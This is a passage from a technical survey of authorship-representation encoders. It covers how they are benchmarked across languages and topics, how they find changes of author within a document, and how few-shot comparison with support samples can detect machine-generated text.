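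DeBERTa-v3 and RoBERTa are masked language models, pretrained by restoring hidden or replaced words and with no training on authorship. Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged their token vectors. DeBERTa-v3-large identified authors better than StyleDistance and CISR, and every masked model beat every general-purpose semantic model on both overall scores. RoBERTa-base scored highest of all on linguistic features, at 78.0 compared with 70.4 for LUAR. Training on authorship therefore helps an encoder recognize individual authors but can weaken its record of ordinary grammatical features. The masked models may have beaten the semantic ones because restoring words requires attention to exact wording, while training on semantic similarity teaches a model to treat different wordings as equal.

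Semantic models had weak results in STEB, but the semantic model multilingual-e5-large was the best at retrieval in AuthBench. The two benchmarks measure different things. In STEB, Rivera Soto and colleagues controlled for topic where they could, and their retrieval queries often combine many texts by one person. An AuthBench query is a single, often short text whose subject may be the most useful clue to its author.

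Some models had an advantage in STEB because their training data overlapped with the tests. The StyleDistance models had trained on one of the seven datasets for linguistic features and two of the eleven for content independence. Without these datasets, StyleDistance's lead over CISR in content independence shrinks from about 12 points to about 2, although the order of the top models stays the same.

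The original ranking did not include LUSR. According to a 2026 update to LUSR's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it has since ranked first on the operational score and third on the definitional one. LUSR's developers reported these results themselves, and Rivera Soto led the work on both LUSR and the benchmark. The lead may partly reflect the mix of tests, since 29 of the 53 clustering datasets contain machine-generated text, which LUSR was designed for.

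### New languages

Researchers have mostly tested whether contrastive encoders work in languages missing from their training data, not whether they can recognise one author across two languages. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested MSR on unseen languages, but Wang notes that these tests did not measure whether it could tell that two texts in different languages share an author.

Older methods lost accuracy when the test texts were in a different language from the training texts. In a study of six nineteenth-century authors, described by Wang, a classifier was right 95 per cent of the time on English texts alone. When the test texts were in Spanish, translating them into English by machine gave 88 per cent. A set of abstract features meant to work in any language gave 79 per cent with translation and about 30 per cent without it. In another study, a classifier trained on Greek fell from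 35 per cent accuracy on Greek to 1 per cent on English translations. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) reports a similar result for machine authors. It tests whether methods can tell which of five language models wrote a book, using 928 books in six languages. When the training and test languages differed, some methods fell almost to zero, while the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa and DeTeCtive, a contrastive method, did much better.

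Performance also varies between languages when each test uses only one. In AuthBench, the best success rate was 42.5 per cent in Chinese and 19.0 per cent in Russian. Multilingual-e5-large performed best in five of the ten languages, while in Arabic a simple comparison of weighted character sequences did slightly better than any other system. The genres of the texts differ between languages, so these gaps do not show that Russian authors are harder to tell apart than Chinese ones.

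STEB tests verification in Dutch, Greek and Spanish and attribution in French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. The three models with the highest averages were all built for English. DeBERTa-v3-large scored 60.9, StyleDistance 58.4 and RoBERTa-large 58.0. The multilingual encoders MSR (48.9) and mStyleDistance (37.3) did not reach the top five.

This contradicted Kim and colleagues' results for MSR, and Rivera Soto and colleagues traced the difference to the handling of long texts. Most encoders accept a limited number of tokens, often 512. STEB splits a longer text into pieces at sentence boundaries, encodes each piece and averages the vectors, whereas Kim and colleagues had cut each text off at the limit. The table compares the two procedures on the same verification data, in AUROC out of 100.

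| Encoder | All pieces, averaged | Text cut off at the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 72.4 | 58.4 | 14.0 |
| CISR | 70.1 | 60.3 | 9.8 |
| LUAR (MUD version) | 69.5 | 58.5 | 11.0 |
| MSR | 69.4 | 67.5 | 1.9 |
| mStyleDistance | 59.9 | 56.9 | 3.1 |

MSR moves from fourth place to first when the texts are cut off, but only because the other encoders' scores fall far more. A likely reason is that a vocabulary made for English breaks Greek or Dutch words into many small pieces, so an English encoder reaches its limit after fewer words. Every encoder does better with the whole text, so the averaged scores are the better guide for anyone who has it. MSR's advantage is limited to needing less text to reach nearly the same result. mStyleDistance comes last both ways.

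### When topic helps

How strongly a shared topic indicates common authorship depends on who the other candidate authors are. In Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit data, 56 per cent of the same-author training pairs come from the same subreddit. If posts by different people were spread evenly over the 100 subreddits, 1 per cent of different-author pairs would share one. A shared subreddit would then be 56 times as common among same-author pairs, and an encoder that ignored it would lose strong evidence. If all the candidates post in the same subreddit, every different-author pair shares it too, so it is useless or even misleading as a cue.

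People who keep to one subject are easiest to find with an encoder that retains topic. Wang cites a test on a Reuters collection in which each journalist covers a fixed beat. LUAR's accuracy did not fall when a language model heavily rewrote the articles, whereas on blogs it fell by 66.5 percentage points. The researchers concluded that LUAR was identifying the Reuters journalists by topic. A high score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that an encoder captures style.

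Authorship verification is less accurate when texts by different authors share a topic. Ma and colleagues found that LUAR's accuracy in verifying the authorship of tweets fell from 72.9 per cent on mixed subjects to 61.8 per cent when all the tweets were about global politics, while that of a prompted Llama-3 fell from 84.9 to 65.9 per cent. They think the systems treated a shared subject as evidence of a shared author. In STEB, too, CISR and StyleDistance overtake LUAR and STAR when the pairs of texts offer no topical clues.

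Attribution is less predictable when many texts by each person are known. The classifier over short sequences identified the right journalist 45.6 per cent of the time among 75 with mixed subjects and 65.8 per cent of the time among 75 who all wrote about global politics. Ma and colleagues suggest that a smaller shared vocabulary makes each person's favourite phrases stand out. But the two groups contained different journalists, and some may have been easier to recognise.

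Whether topic helps match an author's texts across genres depends on the data. Journalists tend to tweet about the subjects they report on, so topic links their tweets to their articles. But in Fincke and Boschee's collection, for which people wrote in several genres, the encoders that had learned to rely less on topic did best.

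## Finding a change of author within one document

Sometimes an investigator has no second text to compare. Someone may have taken over another person's account partway through a discussion, or a student may have copied a few paragraphs into an essay. Researchers then compare the vectors of neighbouring sentences or paragraphs within the document.

PAN has run a shared task on this problem since 2016. In PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026), a system must decide, for every pair of consecutive sentences, whether the author changes between them. The system can learn from other documents beforehand, but it has no outside samples of the writing in the document it is judging. It outputs a 0 or 1 for each pair, with 1 marking a change, so an output that starts 0, 0, 1 places a change between the third and fourth sentences. The task assumes that each sentence has a single author.

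Early systems did badly. According to *Team "better_call_claude"* (Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues, 2025), PAN redefined the task in 2017 and in 2018 asked only whether a document had more than one author. Since 2020, systems have again had to locate the changes. In most years they compared paragraphs, but in 2022 and again from 2025 they worked with single sentences.

### From two vectors to one decision

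Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, describe a typical system. Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors of two neighbouring sentences, each with $f$ numbers. The system joins them and their absolute difference into one long vector $x$, which it passes to a small neural network:

$$x=\bigl[\,u\,;\,v\,;\,|u-v|\,\bigr],\qquad \hat y=\sigma\bigl(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)\bigr)$$

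$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If $\hat y$ exceeds a threshold, the system reports a change of author. With an encoder built on the language model Mistral-7B, $f$ is 1,536, so $x$ has 4,608 numbers. $W_1$ reduces these to 768 numbers, which $W_2$ reduces to one.

The classifier can learn which differences matter, such as responding to a change in punctuation and ignoring a change in subject. Cosine similarity can't learn this, though it needs no labelled documents. The classifier can also learn patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with comparing styles. Because it receives $v$ itself as well as the difference, it can learn that certain sentences usually open a new author's passage, whatever came before them.

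The harder problem is that one sentence contains very little style. Rivera Soto and colleagues noted that style often shows only in a larger sample, but sentences in PAN's 2025 data average 18 to 20 words, and some are a single word, such as "Exactly." If a writer uses a semicolon in one sentence out of ten, two neighbouring sentences by that writer will both lack one 81 per cent of the time. Semicolon use then cannot distinguish the pair from a pair by two people who never use semicolons.

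Longer segments seem to help, though the evidence is indirect. *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) reports the best macro-F1 scores on three levels of difficulty. They were 0.991, 0.887 and 0.863 in 2024, when systems compared paragraphs, and 0.959, 0.825 and 0.830 in 2025, when systems compared sentences. The documents also changed between the two years, so segment length may not explain the whole drop.

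### PAN's three levels

The difficulty levels control how much a change of topic helps in finding a change of author. Easy documents cover several topics, so a new topic often means a new author. Medium documents have less variety of topic, and each hard document covers one topic.

For 2025, Zangerle and colleagues took discussions from four Reddit forums, on world news, politics, history and legal advice. They split the posts into sentences and computed one vector for each sentence's meaning and another for its style. They assembled 6,000 documents per difficulty level, using the similarity between consecutive sentences to set the difficulty. Authors in the hard documents resemble each other in style as well as topic, so losing the topic cue is not the only reason a system scores lower on them than on the easy documents.

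Most neighbouring sentences have the same author. If a share $p$ of the pairs contain no change, a system that always answers "no change" gets a macro-F1 of $p/(1+p)$. Zangerle and colleagues report 0.453 for this strategy on the hard documents, so $p$ is about 0.83 and about one pair in six has a change of author. A system that scores near 0.45 on these documents does no better than always answering "no change".

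STEB tests encoders on the same kind of data without training a classifier. Rivera Soto and colleagues took PAN's collections from 2022 to 2026, balanced the same-author and different-author pairs within each document, and scored each pair by cosine similarity. The results below are AUROC out of 100, where guessing gives 50.

| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 88.9 | 73.4 | 56.0 |
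| STAR | 88.4 | 76.0 | 58.3 |
| LUAR (MUD version) | 86.8 | 73.6 | 61.1 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 77.7 | 62.9 | 55.9 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Jina Embeddings v3 (semantic) | 88.8 | 68.9 | 44.8 |

Jina's model, which has no training on style, nearly ties for first place on the easy level, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model detects style. On the hard level it falls below chance, which means that neighbouring sentences by different authors are usually closer in meaning than those by the same author. This is probably because PAN selects sentences by different people for their similarity, while one person's consecutive sentences can move on to a new point.

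STAR loses 30 points between the easy and hard levels and LUAR loses 26, but CISR loses only 14 and ends up first. One would expect this from CISR's training, which used negatives from the anchor's own conversation. The test also suits CISR unusually well, because many of PAN's hard pairs come from a single Reddit discussion, like the negatives it trained on. Even so, CISR ranks a different-author pair above a same-author pair about a third of the time, which is too often to act on a single boundary.

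### DeBERTa, Mistral and the move from Reddit to fan fiction

Systems trained on PAN's own documents do much better than raw cosine similarity. The two strongest entries overall in 2025 both used DeBERTa: one trained a classifier on its sentence vectors, and the other combined the classifier's loss with a supervised contrastive loss. Encoders built for style did not always help. Schmidt and colleagues started from StyleDistance and fed the whole sequence of sentence vectors to a network, which scored 0.731 on the hard level. Another team started from STAR and scored 0.467, hardly better than always answering "no change".

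Sung and colleagues, at the American defence contractor RTX BBN, asked whether a large language model trained to recognise authors could add something to DeBERTa. They took a version of Mistral-7B made for text search and trained it with LUAR's contrastive method on social media, reviews, e-mails, blogs and fan fiction. They then trained a classifier on the model's vectors and compared it with both DeBERTa systems, which they ran themselves.

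They also used PAN's 2026 data, which has more than ten times as many training sentences. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*) drew this data from fan fiction instead of Reddit to get longer, more coherent passages. All scores in the table are macro-F1.

| System | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.440 | 0.453 | 0.489 | 0.442 |
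| DeBERTa with classifier | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| DeBERTa with supervised contrastive loss | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.550 | 0.489 |
| Mistral, no authorship training | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.613 | 0.676 |
| Mistral with LUAR training | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.682 | 0.740 |
| The same, with neighbouring sentences | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| DeBERTa and LUAR-trained Mistral, with neighbouring sentences | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

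Contrastive training on human authors improved Mistral by 3 points on the hard level of 2025 and by 6 to 7 points on the medium and hard levels of 2026. Further contrastive training on PAN's own sentences added nothing, so the gain came from the other sources. Those sources include fan fiction, and familiarity with the genre may explain some of the larger gain in 2026.

On the hard Reddit documents, DeBERTa still beat Mistral, 0.829 to 0.772, even when Mistral used neighbouring sentences. Joining the two models' vectors gave the best result, 0.844. The combined system was also the best on the medium level in both years and on the hard level in 2026.

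Nearly every score was lower on fan fiction. The supervised contrastive DeBERTa dropped the most, from 0.827 to 0.489 on the hard level, only about 0.05 above the baseline. The drop seems more likely to come from how this system combined its two losses, with settings its developers had chosen for the Reddit data, than from DeBERTa or contrastive training itself. The plain DeBERTa classifier still reached 0.735, and the contrastively trained Mistral reached 0.740.

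The true drops in score may be somewhat larger, because the 2026 scores may be too high. They come from the same validation documents that Sung and colleagues used to choose the decision threshold and the best version of each classifier, while the 2025 scores come from test documents.

The 2026 medium level is particularly hard to score well on. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of its pairs of neighbouring sentences have the same author. If the best system's F1 for these same-author pairs is about 0.98, its overall score of 0.718 implies an F1 of only about 0.46 for changes of author.

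### Were the systems detecting replies?

Sung and colleagues suspect that the high scores on Reddit came partly from transition words. PAN built the 2025 documents from discussions, so a new author's passage often begins as a reply. In the paper's examples, new passages open with "Exactly.", "Ah" or "Yeah", even in a hard document where every sentence is about spy balloons. A classifier can learn that these words start a new comment without comparing the sentence with the one before it. Fan fiction is continuous narrative, so it lacks this signal.

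This explanation fits the fall in scores, but Sung and colleagues did not test it, for example by deleting the opening words and rerunning the systems. The two collections also differ in sentence length, with the 2026 sentences longer at 27 to 30 words, and in the share of boundaries where the author changes.

Their examples also contain real differences in style. In one medium document from 2025, two people discuss the World Cup, and one writes "football" where the other writes "soccer". A reader has to look at several sentences on each side of the boundary to notice this.

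### Adding neighbouring sentences

Sung and colleagues therefore gave the classifier more context. For each possible boundary, the encoder also processed the $k$ sentences before and the $k$ sentences after, with $k$ between 2 and 7. The classifier received the vectors for these two longer passages and the difference between those vectors, along with the original three parts, for a total of $6f$ numbers.

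Adding context raised the LUAR-trained Mistral's score by 1.5 points on the medium level of 2025 and 1.0 on the hard level. In 2026 the gains were 2.5 points on the medium level and 0.3 on the hard level. More context helps only when it comes from the same author. The hard documents of 2025 average about 12 sentences, with a change at one boundary in six, so each author's stretch is only about four sentences long. A wide window will often include text by a third person or by the first author again. Stretches average about 25 sentences on the medium level of 2026, where the gain was largest.

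Which encoder works better also depends on the genre. Sung and colleagues made further documents from the US intelligence programme's collection, each by two to four authors writing in the same genre. On posts from science and technology forums, DeBERTa scored 0.913 and Mistral with context scored 0.755. On written instructions, Mistral scored higher, with 0.694 to DeBERTa's 0.609. They attribute DeBERTa's result on the forum posts to specialised vocabulary and slang. Since they matched the authors by genre but not by subject, DeBERTa may have detected changes of technical subject rather than changes of author.

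A general-purpose chatbot can attempt the task without being trained for it. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) prompted four large language models to find style changes between sentences. The models beat PAN's suggested baselines, which are weak. Sung and colleagues list a score of 0.661 on the hard Reddit documents for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since.

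### Machine-written passages in human documents

A document that a person wrote with help from a language model also has more than one author, so the same comparison should in principle find the machine-written passages. There is little direct evidence for this. A style-change system marks a boundary but does not identify which side a machine wrote. The studies that look for machine-written passages either train on labelled machine text or use scores from existing detectors, so they do not test whether an encoder trained only on human authors could find such passages.

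The closest test comes from Zeng, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education*. They removed sentences from essays by American school pupils and had ChatGPT fill the gaps, which gave 17,136 essays with one to three boundaries. They trained an encoder with a triplet loss to separate human from ChatGPT sentences. To find a boundary, they averaged the vectors of $m$ sentences on each side of every possible position $i$ and measured the distance between the two averages:

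$$d_i=\mathrm{dist}\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=i-m+1}^{i}e_j,\;\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+m}e_j\Bigr)$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector of sentence $j$, and the largest $d_i$ marks the most likely boundary. On essays with one boundary, averaging over a fairly large number of sentences improved on the best competing method by 22 per cent in familiar conditions and by 18 per cent in new ones. The competing methods included GPTZero, a commercial detector. Sentence length did not reveal which sentences were machine-written, since ChatGPT's averaged 22.2 words and the pupils' 22.4.

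Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people located the boundary in a mixed text only 23.4 per cent of the time. Their own method ranks the possible boundaries in an essay and returns the top few, so a teacher using it would be shown boundaries even in an essay that a pupil wrote alone.

Later systems classify individual sentences or words instead. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) reports that the winners of a 2024 competition on mixed texts labelled every token as human or machine. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025) uses contrastive losses to separate human from machine paragraphs, then predicts where each machine passage starts and ends.

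*SenFlow* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested sentence-level detection on 16,000 biomedical abstracts and news articles, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 had rewritten about 30 per cent of the sentences. Its system scored a macro-F1 of 0.940, compared with 0.924 for the previous best. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two detectors that judge a text by how predictable it is and need no training, scored 0.581 and 0.667 on single sentences. Always answering "human" would score about 0.41.

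SenFlow also uses context, linking each sentence to its neighbours and to the sentences most similar to it. During training it learned to give the neighbours 83 per cent of the weight. But it detects more than style. Although Luo and colleagues had excluded documents in which the machine's text changed the overall predictability too much, the machine sentences still differed in length from the human ones around them. The difference was larger for DeepSeek, whose sentences were easier for the trained systems to detect.

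Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, borrow a method from the analysis of time series. An existing detector gives each sentence a score, and the method looks for the position $t$ that best divides the scores into two groups:

$$C(t)=\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\bigl|\bar y_1-\bar y_2\bigr|$$

The two groups are the sentences up to $t$ and the sentences after it, with sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ and average scores $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$. With scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, $C$ is 0.38 after the first sentence, 0.43 after the second, 0.61 after the third and 0.35 after the fourth, so the method places the change after the third. The square root reduces $C$ when one group is very small, which makes the method less likely to split off a single odd sentence. Because scores for short sentences are unreliable, a weighted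 version gives longer sentences more influence.

Li and colleagues tested this on documents in which models such as GPT-5-mini had rewritten one part. They measured error with WindowDiff, which slides a window along the text and counts how often the predicted number of boundaries inside it is wrong.

| Method | Wikipedia answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
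| Prompting the model that did the rewriting | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Weighted change-point method | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Each figure is an average over 100 documents. Judging sentences separately fails on the stories because it reports about 12 too many boundaries per document. The change-point method works with any numerical score, so a sentence's similarity to known machine text could replace the detector's score. However, the published results do not include style representations.

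Li and colleagues also tested their method on texts that people had actually written with a language model, and it again had the lowest WindowDiff error. These texts need a third label for sentences that the person and the model wrote together, which PAN's rule of one author per sentence does not allow.

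## Detecting machine-generated text with encoders trained on human authors

Systems that find machine-written passages inside a document mostly learn from labelled machine text. An encoder trained only on human writing could do without these labels if a language model has a consistent style, as a human author does. The same weights produce everything a model writes, so its wording and sentence patterns may stay similar across prompts. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this hypothesis in their 2024 paper on few-shot detection.

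The hypothesis requires that a model's texts lie close together in the encoder's space and that few people's texts lie among them. The encoder was trained on comments by five million Reddit users. The comments date from no later than October 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so they contain practically no machine-generated text of the kind the detector looks for.

### From a support sample to a score

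The procedure needs no further training. Given $k$ texts from the model of interest, the detector encodes each text $x_i$ as a vector $f(x_i)$, averages the vectors, and compares the average $c$ with the vector of a new text $q$:

$$c=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(x_i),\qquad \text{score}(q)=\cos\bigl(c,f(q)\bigr)$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each, and the two support texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has length $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.949$. A new text by the same model has the vector (0.96, 0.28), of length 1, and a text by a person has the vector (0, 1). Their scores are

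$$\frac{0.9\times 0.96+0.3\times 0.28}{0.949}\approx 1.00,\qquad \frac{0.9\times 0+0.3\times 1}{0.949}\approx 0.32.$$

Any threshold between the two scores separates the texts. The result would be less reliable with a single support text. With only (1, 0), the human text scores 0 and the machine text scores 0.96. With only (0.8, 0.6), they score 0.6 and 0.94. An unlucky choice of support text can therefore bring a person's writing much closer to the threshold.

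The right threshold also depends on how many texts go into each vector. Suppose all text vectors have length 1 and the vectors of one source have the mean $\mu$, with $R^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Two independent texts from that source then have an expected similarity of $R^2$, and the average of $k$ texts has an expected squared length of

$$R^2+\frac{1-R^2}{k}.$$

Averaging more texts makes the average vector shorter, because the differences between texts cancel out. Cosine similarity divides by vector length, so scores rise with $k$, the number of texts averaged. If $R^2$ is 0.5, two single texts have an expected similarity of 0.5, while two averages of five texts each have an expected similarity of about 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

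Similarities between different sources also rise when texts are grouped. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) used LUAR on a collection of blogs and found that the average similarity between two different bloggers was 0.40 for single posts and 0.63 for groups of five. A threshold of 0.5 that worked on single posts would flag most people if the detector compared groups of five.

In the 2024 paper, LUAR pools the support texts with its trained attention layer and max pooling instead of a plain average, and it pools the new texts the same way. To detect several models at once, the detector keeps one support vector per model and counts only the best match. Each added model gives a human text another chance to match by accident, so the threshold has to rise as the list grows.

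### The first test

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested five kinds of writing: Amazon reviews, abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, peer reviews of research papers (PeerRead), WikiHow guides and Wikipedia articles. They left out Reddit because the encoder had trained on it. For the Amazon reviews, they gave ChatGPT and Llama-2 a real review and asked for another in the style of its author. The other four kinds came from M4, a public collection with texts by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama-2, OpenAI's older Davinci, Cohere's model and several open models such as BLOOMZ and Dolly.

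Each text was cut at the last sentence boundary before the 128th token, and the texts were grouped by source in fives or tens. Every group by a model served once as the support sample. The queries were the model's other groups and all the human groups from the same kind of writing. A score for "five texts" therefore applies to comparing two samples of up to 640 tokens each, roughly a page, where all the texts in a sample share a source, and not to judging one short post.

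The table gives the partial AUROC, averaged over the kinds of writing, the models and the support samples. It also includes ProtoNet and MAML, two few-shot methods trained on machine text. ProtoNet is a RoBERTa encoder trained on texts by people and older language models. It compares new texts with averaged support vectors, much as the style-based detector does. MAML adjusts a copy of its model to each support sample.

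| Encoder or method | Training data | 5 texts | 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Reddit | 0.868 | 0.958 |
| LUAR | Reddit, Twitter, Stack Exchange | 0.886 | 0.968 |
| LUAR | Reddit, then older language models and people | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| CISR | Reddit, pairs controlled for topic | 0.839 | 0.933 |
| ProtoNet | Older language models and people | 0.871 | 0.948 |
| MAML | Older language models and people | 0.662 | 0.685 |
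| SBERT | Pairs of texts with similar meaning | 0.621 | 0.716 |

At false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent, the Reddit-trained LUAR detects on average 74 per cent of groups of five machine-generated texts and 92 per cent of groups of ten. CISR detects 68 and 87 per cent, and SBERT, which represents meaning, detects only 24 and 43 per cent.

LUAR's results against ProtoNet are the best evidence here for the hypothesis. ProtoNet was trained on labelled machine text and has about 40 million more parameters, yet LUAR nearly matched it with five texts and passed it with ten. Rivera Soto and colleagues write that CISR outperforms the methods trained on machine text, but in these averages ProtoNet is slightly ahead of CISR with both five and ten texts.

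ProtoNet falls far behind LUAR and CISR when the detector has to flag text by any of several models, given a support sample from each. Averaged over the five kinds of writing, with five texts, LUAR scores 0.82, CISR 0.81, ProtoNet 0.64 and SBERT 0.57. Contrastive training on writing by millions of people seems to produce a space where many sources can each have their own region, while ProtoNet had learned from only a few machine sources.

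Averages also hide large differences between kinds of writing.

| Writing | LUAR, 5 texts | LUAR, 10 texts | CISR, 5 texts | CISR, 10 texts | SBERT, 5 texts | SBERT, 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.841 |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.894 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.713 |
| Peer reviews | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.819 | 0.946 | 0.623 | 0.738 |
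| WikiHow guides | 0.861 | 0.964 | 0.659 | 0.814 | 0.659 | 0.757 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.753 | 0.919 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

LUAR perfectly separates human from machine-written Amazon reviews but catches only about 41 per cent of machine-written Wikipedia samples with five texts. CISR is almost perfect on abstracts but no better than SBERT on five WikiHow texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues consider peer reviews the hardest material because they contain a small variety of words and word pairs, which leaves less style to measure. For LUAR, though, Wikipedia is harder. Its articles follow strict conventions and editors revise one another's sentences, so the human texts may also show less individual style.

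The published standard errors, around 0.001, understate the uncertainty in these figures. M4 has only about 3,000 human texts each for abstracts, WikiHow and Wikipedia, which makes about 300 groups of ten if the groups do not overlap. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the partial AUROC therefore depends on the three human groups that most resemble machine text. The standard errors come from averaging over very many support samples, all of which are tested against the same few human groups.

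A second run used ten texts cut to at most 32 tokens each.

| Encoder or method | AUROC | Partial AUROC | Human groups flagged when 95% of machine groups are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR, Reddit | 0.988 | 0.909 | 5.3% |
| ProtoNet | 0.979 | 0.906 | 9.3% |
| SBERT | 0.967 | 0.809 | 14.5% |
| CISR | 0.961 | 0.797 | 14.4% |
| LUAR, with older language models added | 0.891 | 0.731 | 33.9% |

LUAR had a higher partial AUROC with ten very short texts than with five longer ones (0.909 against 0.868), although the ten contain at most half as many tokens in total. Additional texts seem to reveal more of a model's habits than additional sentences from the same text. The short texts also suit LUAR because it is usually trained on 32-token excerpts. The first four methods all have an AUROC above 0.96, but using them to catch 95 per cent of machine groups would mean wrongly flagging between 5 and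 15 per cent of human groups.

### Adding machine text to the training data

Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried training on machine text, which seems natural if the goal is detection. They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and OPT, two families of older and cheaper models, and prompted them with posts from two political forums on Reddit, under many settings for how the models choose the next word. They then continued LUAR's training on batches that were half human and half machine text, treating each size of each model as a separate author.

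The extra training gave a small and unreliable benefit. Partial AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.877 with five texts but fell from 0.958 to 0.940 with ten, where the detector missed 12 per cent of machine groups instead of 8. With ten short texts it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. With five texts, the extra training improved detection in abstracts and Wikipedia articles but harmed it in peer reviews and WikiHow guides. Continued training on four old models and one subject may have taught the encoder their peculiarities and weakened some of the distinctions it had learned from millions of people. Adding human authors from Twitter and Stack Exchange, by contrast, improved the score with both five and ten texts.

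In another experiment, Rivera Soto and colleagues used no support sample. They kept the Reddit-trained LUAR fixed and trained a small classifier on its vectors to separate human writing from text by GPT-2 and OPT. The classifier reached a partial AUROC of 0.855 on new texts by those same models, but 0.540 on texts by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2 about the same political subjects, which means it caught about 8 per cent of them. RoBERTa, trained for the same task, dropped from 0.967 to 0.536.

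So a classifier could not learn from GPT-2 and OPT what distinguishes machine text in general, even with LUAR's vectors as input. The vectors may separate ChatGPT's texts from people's, but the detector needs the support sample to locate ChatGPT's texts. Some of the gap probably arises because the classifier classified single documents, while the few-shot scores come from groups of five or ten.

### One example or five

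The paper that introduced LUSR, the encoder trained to restore human texts from machine paraphrases, repeats the few-shot test on the same material. Rivera Soto and colleagues compare support samples of one and five texts. "Any of several" again means the detector has a support sample from each model and is used to detect text from all of them.

| Encoder | One model, 1 text | One model, 5 texts | Any of several, 1 text | Any of several, 5 texts |
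|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| LUAR | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| CISR | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SBERT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With one example of machine-generated text, LUAR detects about 20 per cent of such texts at false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent, and LUSR detects 38 per cent. With five examples, the shares rise to 74 and 92 per cent, and LUSR does about as well as LUAR does with ten. LUSR also outperforms the other encoders when the task is to detect text from several models.

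In the five-example columns, all twelve scores for the older encoders and ProtoNet, six for one model and six for several, equal the 2024 results to two decimals. But in 2024 a query was a group of five texts, and LUAR pooled each group itself. The 2026 paper describes single texts as queries, plain averages of the support vectors and 1,000 random draws of support samples. These changes would be unlikely to leave all twelve scores the same, so the researchers probably reused the earlier figures or the earlier grouping. If LUSR judged single texts while its rivals judged groups of five, its real lead is larger than the one in the table. If LUSR also judged groups of five, its score of 0.96 doesn't show how well it performs on a single short text.

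The rerun also uses the same machine authors as before, none newer than 2023, so it compares encoders but does not test whether later models are harder to recognise.

### Results from other groups

The main positive results share authors. Rivera Soto led the 2024 paper, the LUSR paper and the STEB benchmark. Barry Chen and Nicholas Andrews worked with him on the first two and on LUAR. Other groups have since obtained encouraging results, but with different procedures.

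Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2026), in *Evaluating Style Embeddings for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, used a range of publicly available style encoders to turn texts into vectors, then trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the vectors. They tested different pairings of encoder and classifier on *MGTBench* (2023), a widely used benchmark for detectors, and report that the approach matched or exceeded the best existing results and carried over well to other kinds of text and other language models.

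This is independent evidence that style vectors contain the information a detector needs. It is weaker evidence that a model can be treated as one more author, because a supervised classifier learns from labelled human and machine texts and can use any direction in the vectors that separates them, even if a model's texts do not resemble each other. The benchmark's standard measures are accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the full AUROC, none of which isolates performance below a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Durandard and colleagues attribute the suitability of style encoders partly to their content independence, but LUAR, which shows very little content independence on STEL-or-Content, beat CISR on average in the 2024 test.

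*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) controls subject matter more tightly. Each of its 600 items has an opening written by a person, the real continuation, and a continuation by GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Because both continuations follow the same opening, an encoder could not rely on the subject alone. The items cover academic prose, news, fiction, blogs, speech transcripts and film or television scripts. A fixed style encoder was 82 per cent accurate on the GPT-4o items, which is better than GPT-4o itself acting as a judge but still far too low for accusing anyone of using AI. The judge was slightly better on the Llama items, at 85 per cent, and clearly better on fiction and academic prose, while the encoder was more accurate on speech and scripts.

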